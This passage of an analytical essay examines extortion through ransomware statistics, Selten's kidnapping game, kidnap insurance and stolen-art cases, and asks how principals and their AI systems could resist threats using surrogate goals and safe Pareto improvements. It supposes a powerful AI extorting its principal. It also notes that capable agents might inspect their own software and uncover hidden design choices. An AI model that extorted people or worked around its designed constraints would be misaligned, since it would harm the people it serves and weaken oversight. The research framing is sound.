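More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell security services, and the figures conflict. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports an estimate by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, that the share of victims paying fell from 63% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports that the share rose from 14% to 24% among ransomware victims helped by S-RM, a consultancy that responded to more than 800 cyber incidents in 2025. Verizon's annual report on data breaches implies that about 31% paid in 2025, if Paubox's *Why 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay last year* quotes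 it correctly.

These estimates for 2025 are close to one another and not far from the Dutch figure. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 48%, but it counts only victims whose data the attackers encrypted. A company that pays and tells nobody may not appear in any of these sources. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that Dutch companies report only about 40% of attacks to the police.

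S-RM's figures also suggest that backups protect victims less than they used to. IDM reports that 30% of its clients with fully viable backups still paid, compared with 24% of all victims. The attackers had stolen data in 80% of the cases, and recovering files was no longer the main reason for paying.

### Secrets that backups can't restore

A backup restores a company's files but not their secrecy. Once attackers have copied customers' medical records or the plans for a new product, they can threaten to publish them, and no amount of money can undo publication. As more companies learned to restore their files, criminals had good reason to threaten the files' secrecy.

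Some groups stopped encrypting files and relied on stolen data to extort their victims. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the CL0P gang developed this method in 2021. The gang bought details of a previously unknown flaw in Accellion's file-transfer software, copied data from more than 100 organizations that used it, and demanded money from each of them. Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, estimates that about a quarter paid and that CL0P earned tens of millions of dollars.

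By the third quarter of 2025, only 19% of the victims in Coveware's cases paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it, compared with 23% of all victims, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* If irreplaceability were all that mattered, data theft should have worked better than encryption. Coveware thinks the early victims of data theft paid partly because they couldn't tell what had been taken and hoped payment would make the problem go away.

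Stolen data is also a weaker hostage than a person, because the victim can't verify that the thief has given it up. Parents can see when a kidnapper has returned their child, but a thief who promises to delete a file may keep a copy. However much the victim values its secrets, it has little reason to pay for a promise it doesn't believe. An extortionist therefore needs a target, such as a town, that the victim can't replace and that the extortionist can verifiably spare.

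A growth maximizer has secrets too. If a thief published its model weights, backups wouldn't restore its advantage. The principal has the same weakness and may also hold private information about people it wants to protect.

### Selten's kidnapping game

Kidnappers threaten something that no backup can restore, so we might expect them to get almost everything a family owns. The game theorist Reinhard Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, showed why they might get much less. As Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) explain in *Kidnapping model*, his game has six steps:

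1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he doesn't, nobody gains or loses anything.
2. He demands a ransom, *D*.
3. The family offers an amount, *C*, between nothing and *D*.
4. The kidnapper may lose his temper and kill the hostage. The probability of this is *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), where *a* is between 0 and 1, so it is zero if the family offers the full ransom and *a* if it offers nothing.
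5. If he stays calm, he chooses whether to kill the hostage or accept *C* and let the hostage go.
6. The police catch him with probability *q*. If he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

Selten solved the game by working backwards. At step 5, a calm kidnapper always releases the hostage, because killing would earn him nothing and could bring a harsher punishment. All his leverage therefore comes from step 4, where he might act against his own interests. If the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing *W*, it should pay the full demand as long as

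*D* ≤ *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*)

If the kidnapper demands more than this, the family offers less than he demanded, and if he demands far too much, it offers nothing. So he does best by demanding exactly this amount.

Suppose someone holds the principal's town hostage, and the principal values the town as much as 5,000 in wealth. If *a* is 0.1 and the chance of capture is one in five, the best demand is about 568. The principal keeps nearly half of its fortune of 1,000, even though it would give up everything to prevent certain destruction. For the growth maximizer's plant, with a *W* of 12, the best demand is about 1.4. Doubt about the threat reduces both ransoms by the same proportion, so the town's ransom is still more than 400 times the plant's.

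The game also explains why the town would attract more threats. The kidnapper acts only if *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W* is greater than *qX*, where *X* is what he would lose if the police caught him after a release. If *X* is 100, *qX* is 20. The left-hand side is about 455 for the town and 1.1 for the plant, so he threatens only the town.

Better policing raises the best ransom demand, because the principal is more likely to get its money back. If the chance of capture rises from one in five to one in two, the best demand rises from 568 to 909. The kidnapper's expected income stays the same, but he is more likely to go to prison, so kidnapping becomes less attractive. Iqbal and colleagues warn that if the police are more likely to catch him after a release than after a killing, even a calm kidnapper may prefer to kill.

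A hostile state or a powerful AI may have no police to fear. If *q* is zero, threatening the town is always worthwhile in this game, unless the enemy risks retaliation instead of prison. Such an enemy might also commit to carrying out its threats more reliably than a bad-tempered criminal would. If *a* were 0.9, the best demand would be about 2,370, which is more than the principal owns.

### How kidnap insurers hold down ransoms

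Real ransoms are often even lower than Selten's game would suggest. According to the economist Anja Shortland's *Kidnap*, many companies and charities that send staff to dangerous countries buy kidnap insurance, and about 20 underwriters at Lloyd's of London dominate this market. The insurers hire experienced negotiators to advise the family or employer. Shortland reports in *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016) that most kidnappings by criminals can end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and that about 98% of insured victims come home safely.

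Parents value a child at far more than $10,000, but negotiators keep the ransom down by managing what the kidnappers believe they can get, as *Held to ransom* describes (Shortland, 2019). If possible, a relatively poor party does the talking, such as the hostage's family or a struggling subsidiary of the employer. Companies don't tell employees about their kidnap insurance, so a frightened hostage can't reveal it. The negotiator also makes sure the family never raises its offer in response to a threat of violence, because the kidnappers would then make a worse threat.

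Kidnappers also have to feed, guard and hide their hostage. In The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*, Shortland explains that they let the hostage go when holding on would cost more than they expect the next offer to add. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta reliably released hostages within a week for about $10,000. Insurers want kidnappers to break even at best, since a profitable kidnapping encourages others. Somali pirates used to hijack a few ships a year for ransoms in the low six figures. Then some nervous negotiators offered millions for faster releases, and piracy grew until it threatened world trade.

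The hostage's value therefore sets only an upper limit on the ransom, and a skilled negotiator can settle far below it. This supports the third view, that the target's conduct matters more than what it owns. But the families and employers nearly always pay something, whereas 89% of the Dutch companies with fully working backups paid nothing.

The insurers' methods depend on conditions that may not hold between great powers. Kidnappers can't easily find out how rich a family is, but an AI that wanted to extort a principal might know exactly what it owned. Some ransomware groups already know this about their victims. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of one gang's negotiations, describes how the gang's members read stolen files to work out what a victim could afford. They quoted bank balances to some victims and told others that their insurance would cover the ransom. An enemy with missiles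 pointed at a town can also wait more easily than kidnappers, who have to feed their hostages.

Cyber insurers haven't managed to keep ransoms down the way kidnap insurers have. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* reports on a workshop of specialists in both crimes. The participants thought kidnap insurers had developed shared rules that kept any one firm from overpaying, while cyber insurers had not agreed on how to negotiate, especially over stolen data. Kidnap insurance dates from the 1930s, so its underwriters had decades to learn from their mistakes. A principal facing its first serious threat would not have that experience.

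Low ransoms also understate what people pay. Shortland points out that companies in lawless areas often pay whoever holds power locally *not* to kidnap their staff. They may do this indirectly, by using a particular taxi company or hiring a recommended firm of guards. Such payments work much like a tax and don't show up in any count of kidnappings or ransoms.

### One soldier for 1,027 prisoners

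Insurers can't legally help pay groups that governments have designated as terrorists, so governments often have to negotiate with those groups themselves. Shortland thinks governments negotiate badly because they have no clear budget and want a quick settlement. Israel, however, negotiated slowly and still gave up a great deal.

In June 2006, Palestinian militants tunneled out of Gaza and attacked an Israeli tank. They killed two of its crew and captured a third, a 19-year-old corporal named Gilad Shalit. Israel had a much stronger army and sent troops into Gaza within days, but it couldn't find him. In October 2011, it agreed to release 1,027 prisoners in exchange for Shalit. Many of the prisoners were serving life sentences for deadly attacks.

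Israel could replace the tank, and nobody would have expected it to release even one murderer to get it back. A modern tank is probably worth more to an army than one corporal, but Israel drafts most of its young people, and many parents could imagine their own child in Shalit's place.

Israel refused to free some of the best-known prisoners Hamas wanted, including the Fatah politician Marwan Barghouti. But it did release Yahya Sinwar, who went on to lead Hamas in Gaza and helped plan the attack of October 7, 2023, in which militants killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The rabbis whose cap on ransoms Dewan modeled had feared that high ransoms would lead to more hostage-taking.

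This case shows that a rich, well-armed state with experience of hostage-takers can still give up an enormous amount for one person. It is an extreme case, which people remember because the concession was so large, so it doesn't show how often strong states give way.

### Stolen paintings

Famous paintings are irreplaceable too, but thieves have had much less success in ransoming them. In 1961 a thief took Goya's portrait of the Duke of Wellington from the National Gallery in London, shortly after Britain had acquired it for £140,000. The authorities received letters demanding the same sum for a charity to buy television licences for the poor. They refused, and the painting was returned four years later without a ransom. In 1994 thieves stole a version of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* from Norway's National Gallery and asked for $1 million. The gallery refused to pay, and the police recovered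 the picture within three months.

One reason is that museum directors, unlike the parents of a kidnapped child, answer to trustees and the public. They may love a painting, but they have others to protect from the next thief. Another is that the thief has little to gain from carrying out a threat to destroy the work. A famous painting has almost no resale value, since any honest buyer would recognize it, but the thief may still be able to use it to bargain for a lighter sentence.

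Insurance can also turn an irreplaceable painting into a sum of money. In 1994 thieves in Frankfurt stole two Turners on loan from the Tate gallery in London. The insurers paid the Tate £24 million and became the legal owners of the missing pictures. Like a growth maximizer, they had no particular attachment to Turner, and in 1998 they sold their rights back to the Tate for £8 million.

The Tate still wanted the paintings themselves. An owner who cared only about money would have kept the £24 million and stopped looking, but the Tate paid more than £3 million through a German lawyer for help in recovering the paintings. It described this as a payment for information, not a ransom, and had both back by the end of 2002.

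Thieves can't count on finding a buyer for something irreplaceable, either. In 1990 thieves took 13 works from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, including a Vermeer and Rembrandt's only known seascape. The museum now offers $10 million for their return, but nobody has collected it. Whoever has the works may fear that claiming the reward would lead to arrest. The men who tried to ransom *The Scream* had good reason to fear arrest, because one of the supposed buyers they negotiated with was an undercover detective from London.

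## Whether irreplaceable things can be protected from threats, and at what cost

A gallery can fit better locks to stop thieves from holding a painting to ransom. A human-centered principal that loves a town would find it harder to protect, because the people there want to go on living in it. The principal could shelter them, hide how much it cares about them, steer threats towards something harmless, or find allies who would punish an attacker. It could do any of these without loving the town less, but each has drawbacks.

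### Shelters, dispersal and storage

During the Second World War, the National Gallery in London hid its paintings in a slate quarry in Wales. Bombs damaged the gallery, but the paintings survived. The public could not see them while they were hidden, and Londoners minded this enough that in 1942 the gallery began to risk bringing back one picture a month.

Shelters reduce what an enemy can reach, but a principal may have to protect most of what it values before the ransom falls. In the earlier example, the principal has wealth of 1,000 and values its town at 5,000. If it moves half of that value underground, the enemy can still threaten the other 2,500 and demand the whole 1,000. The most the principal would pay starts to fall only once more than four-fifths of the town is safe. When the threat is doubtful, less protection is enough to lower the ransom. In Selten's kidnapping game, the kidnapper's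 best demand is proportional to what the family stands to lose, so by the same rule, sheltering half the town would cut the demand from 568 to 284.

Dispersal works less well for people than for model weights, because people can't be copied. The principal could move a town's 5,000 residents to ten villages, so that one missile would threaten only 500 of them. But an enemy with ten missiles could still demand everything by threatening all ten villages, and the principal would have broken up the community it wanted to protect. People also resist being moved. Britain evacuated about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, from its cities in September 1939, and many went home within months because the expected bombing had not started.

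Christiano suggested storing people and reviving them later, an extreme form of protection that he thought would work but that few would welcome. A vault would be much easier to guard than a city. But everyone inside would lose years with anyone who stayed outside, and the city's way of life would stop. A principal might reasonably prefer to pay a large ransom. Sleeping people also can't check that their AI systems still obey them, and a single vault would put all the hostages in one place.

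If the technology stored a digital scan of each person, the principal could keep copies in several vaults, as it does with model weights. The principal would then have to decide whether a revived copy was the person it loved or only a duplicate, like the friend in Grau's thought experiment. A thief who stole one copy could also hold it hostage, and keeping copies in other vaults wouldn't protect the stolen one.

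Protection also slows a principal's growth, though perhaps not for long. If it spends 100 of its 1,000 on shelters while an equal rival spends nothing, its share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to about 47%. Spending 1% of its wealth every year would leave it about 63% poorer than the rival after a century. But a town doesn't grow at 25% a year, so the cost of guarding it should shrink as a share of the principal's wealth, unless the enemy's weapons become more powerful just as quickly.

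### Hiding what one loves

An enemy can only aim threats at what it believes a principal values. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* mentions misrepresenting one's values as a possible defense but does not develop the idea. A principal might claim to care equally about ten towns when it really cares about only one, so that an enemy wouldn't know which to threaten.

It would be hard for the principal to keep its favorite town secret. The enemy could threaten each town in turn, with little effort, and watch how the principal responded. To hide its favorite, the principal would have to respond the same way every time, either paying to save towns it didn't care about or risking the one it loved. Building shelters in only one town would also reveal the favorite.

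Concealment also makes trade harder. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can acquire most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, people with conventional ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way and people who want as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies within reach, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted.

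A principal could offer a growth maximizer a similar bargain, giving up its claim to some distant galaxies if the maximizer left Earth alone. The maximizer would gain far more matter and energy than it gave up. But the offer would reveal that the principal valued Earth far above its worth as raw material, which is what an extortionist would want to know. The principal could use an intermediary, as art collectors sometimes do at auctions, but then it would have to trust the intermediary with the secret.

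Allies also need to know what the principal loves. They can't credibly promise to retaliate for an attack on a village if nobody has told them it matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a related problem in research on threats. Learning about the subject can make threats more likely, so people are reluctant to publish what they find. That reluctance must also make it harder for potential victims to learn how to defend themselves.

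### Threats against a platinum sphere

Another approach is to give the enemy something else to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in 2017.

Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort her by threatening to kill her. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

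Humans can't easily change what they care about, though Baumann suggests that strong reactions to burning a flag or a holy book may work a little like an extra goal. An AI system that manages a principal's wealth is a better candidate because its developers could give it such a goal from the start.

The surrogate goal protects Alice's life but not her money. If the principal's AI cared about the sphere as much as the principal cares about its town, an enemy could still demand all 1,000. The surrogate goal helps when bargaining fails. Suppose that happens in 5% of cases and the enemy then carries out its threat. Without a surrogate goal, the principal's expected loss from each threat against the town is 250, while the growth maximizer's expected loss from a threat against an ordinary plant is only 0.6. A surrogate goal that worked perfectly would remove both losses, so it would help the principal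 much more, but it would not change the difference in ransoms.

The principal can't solve this by telling its AI to ignore threats about spheres, because the enemy would then go back to threatening the town. For the same reason, Baumann thinks Alice should respond to the new threats as she would have responded to the old ones. If surrogate threats worked less well than the originals, Bob might also punish her for the change by targeting her life. If they worked better, perhaps because making a sphere is legal and murder is not, she would attract more extortion.

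This balance is hard to get right because the price of platinum may change and different enemies may find spheres easier or harder to make. Bob might also threaten both to kill Alice and to make a sphere, which would put more pressure on her. Baumann suggests making Alice's dislike grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one.

Bob must also believe that Alice's values have really changed. After the change, she has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns that she hates the sphere can threaten to make one. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change beforehand. He also hopes that advanced AI systems will be able to verify each other's goals by running accurate simulations.

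The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a similar idea and thought it would fail because the agent wouldn't keep its new goal. Once Alice cared about platinum spheres, she might protect them with another surrogate, or remove the goal so that nobody could use it against her. Baumann replies that she could also care about keeping her new values, though he admits it isn't clear how to build such a commitment into an AI.

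If Alice's whole family wants her to live, Bob can pressure all of them by threatening to kill her, but only Alice by threatening to make her sphere. He may therefore prefer the original threat unless the family coordinates its surrogate goals. The same problem would arise with a town that many people love.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their setting, people let representatives bargain for them. A safe Pareto improvement changes the representatives' instructions in a way that leaves no party worse off than under the original instructions, whatever the representatives would have done.

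In one example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country can demand the desert or yield it, and can either raise an army or send only its leader. Each does better with an army whatever the other does, so both would normally raise one. If both then demanded the desert, they would fight a devastating war.

The two parliaments can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, and to dislike a clash between two unarmed leaders as much as they would have disliked a war. The representatives have the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have blundered into a war, they now end up making incompatible demands without armies. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, because otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbor.

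The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of the payoffs. It doesn't require anyone to predict whether there would have been a war, or to agree on who deserves the desert.

It may be hard to prove that a representative dislikes a harmless clash as much as a war. According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, this requires a very clear view of how the representative makes decisions, which seems unattainable when people make those decisions in their heads. They propose token games, in which both sides write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time. The sides agree beforehand what they will do in reality for each combination of choices, so an observer can check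 whether they keep their word.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve and both do very badly if both dare. The table shows each player's payoff.

| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
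| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players should make the same choices as in the original game. The better payoffs are possible because the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would normally never concede, since swerving is always better. But if the papers show that the first player dared and the second swerved, the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8, leaving them with 5 and 3.

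To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes. Letting players pay each other made improvements more common and more valuable than earlier methods had. It also tended to make agreeing on which improvement to adopt harder, because players could use payments to divide the gains in many ways.

An enemy that maximizes growth has a reason to accept an arrangement like this, because carrying out a threat uses up its resources. If burning the town would take 6 units of those resources, the principal could choose a surrogate that takes only 5 to destroy and be just as willing to pay to protect either one. The enemy should then prefer to threaten the surrogate, unless it wants the town destroyed anyway, perhaps because the town's factories serve a competitor.

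An enemy might still refuse to take part. In a 2026 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthony DiGiovanni explains that each side may worry that the other will demand more once a breakdown is harmless, much as an insured driver may take more risks. Each side might also insist on a different improvement, which would bring back the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines "renegotiation", in which agents keep their original demands but look for a less destructive outcome if those demands clash. Under certain conditions each agent would prefer to take part, but the proof assumes that the agents commit at the same time and can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments.

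DiGiovanni's agenda suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A sensible safety rule could also prevent their adoption. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a war might leave nobody alive to approve a surrogate goal. A principal with obedient AI would therefore do better to decide on surrogate goals in peacetime.

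### Language models and burned money

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build surrogate goals into language models. They wanted a model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an equally expensive threat to harm the person it worked for.

GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy an overpriced listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumors about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model decides whether to give in.

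The researchers compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which means further training on example responses
- a three-step method, in which the model first decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten text in a fresh conversation
- the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting

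They usually sampled 20 responses to each scenario and compared how often the model gave in to each kind of threat. Fine-tuning matched these rates most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The models' strange default behavior complicated the test. In early trials, some models hardly ever gave in to any threat, which would have made it trivial to treat the two kinds of threat alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers had to adjust their prompts so that the models gave in to some real threats and were less likely to give in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

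They also looked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning when nobody had made a threat. For example, a model that gave too much weight to its surrogate goal might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burned banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 if it didn't. The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mainly because the model refused more questions, while the three-step method had little or no effect on those scores.

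Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method overall. It works partly because the model that makes the final decision isn't told that the threat is harmless. A more capable agent that could remember the earlier steps or inspect its own software might discover that the threat is harmless and refuse more often. The models in the experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the agents of late 2026, which might follow complicated instructions more reliably but might also be more likely to work out what they haven't been told.

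The experiments tested only the target's behavior, not whether an extortionist would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to threaten it. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a real restaurant owner might answer rumors with an advertising campaign. It is hard to say what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Allies, majorities and laws

A principal could instead try to deter threats. Christiano pointed out that a majority can stop a minority. If human groups control 99% of the world's resources, they could together disarm an AI that controls 1%, rather than having to match its every threat. This would protect the town and its owner's wealth without changing anyone's values. But the majority would have to act before the minority could do serious harm, and if growth maximizers controlled half of all resources, there would be no majority to stop them.

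Allies can also promise to retaliate. If burning the town costs the enemy 6 and the principal would pay 1,000 to save it, allies have to add 994 in retaliation to make the attack cost as much as the ransom. A growth maximizer would pay at most 12 to save an ordinary plant, so adding 6 would be enough. Spread over 99 groups, the larger punishment comes to about 10 each, but 98 of them would be paying to defend another group's town.

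In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann calls defense against extortion a public good because everyone benefits from fewer threats but would prefer that others provide the defense. He expects the most vulnerable agents to contribute most. They may get more help from people who object to extortion in general than from people who share their values, since few outsiders will care about the particular thing they want to protect. Persuading others to value it would bring in more defenders, but Baumann warns that spreading one's values also makes them a more likely target.

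If a hundred groups love the same cathedral, an enemy might demand payment from all of them. Each group would hope the others paid, and would worry that it could pay and still lose the cathedral because another group refused. Baumann thinks this could make extortion less attractive. The cathedral would still be in danger from an enemy that had already committed itself to the threat.

Laws could spread the burden more fairly and save each victim from having to look for allies. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not convinced that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be "mutually agreeable and stable". They say they have not studied the question in depth, and Forethought's essay doesn't explain in detail why such a system might fail. Baumann notes that an agent has less interest in preventing extortion if it expects to make threats but never receive them, which is one possible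 reason.

A growth maximizer may be close to that position. It could gain up to 1,000 by threatening a town and would lose at most 12 when someone threatened an ordinary plant, so it would lose more than it gained from a law against extortion. If it depended on the single plant whose destruction would lose it 910, it would have a much better reason to agree. The principal could pay it to accept the law, though this payment would look a lot like a ransom. Even a law that suited both sides at first might not last if one of them became much stronger.

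The law would also need to distinguish threats from trade, which is hard in cases like the forest and the solar panels. A majority powerful enough to enforce the law might also harm minorities. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that under majority rule most people could ban things that matter enormously to a minority, and the minority's ancient town might be one of them.

They worry most about what happens if threats continue. On many moral views, terrible outcomes count for more than good ones of the same size, or take fewer resources to produce. Enemies might then destroy most of the future's value by using only a small fraction of the world's resources to carry out threats.

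But people with good values could lose heavily even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that such people would be less willing to threaten others, so they might keep paying extortionists without ever gaining from threats of their own. If a principal gave up 5% of its wealth to extortionists every year, after ten years it would have about 40% less than if nobody had threatened it, even though none of its towns had been destroyed.
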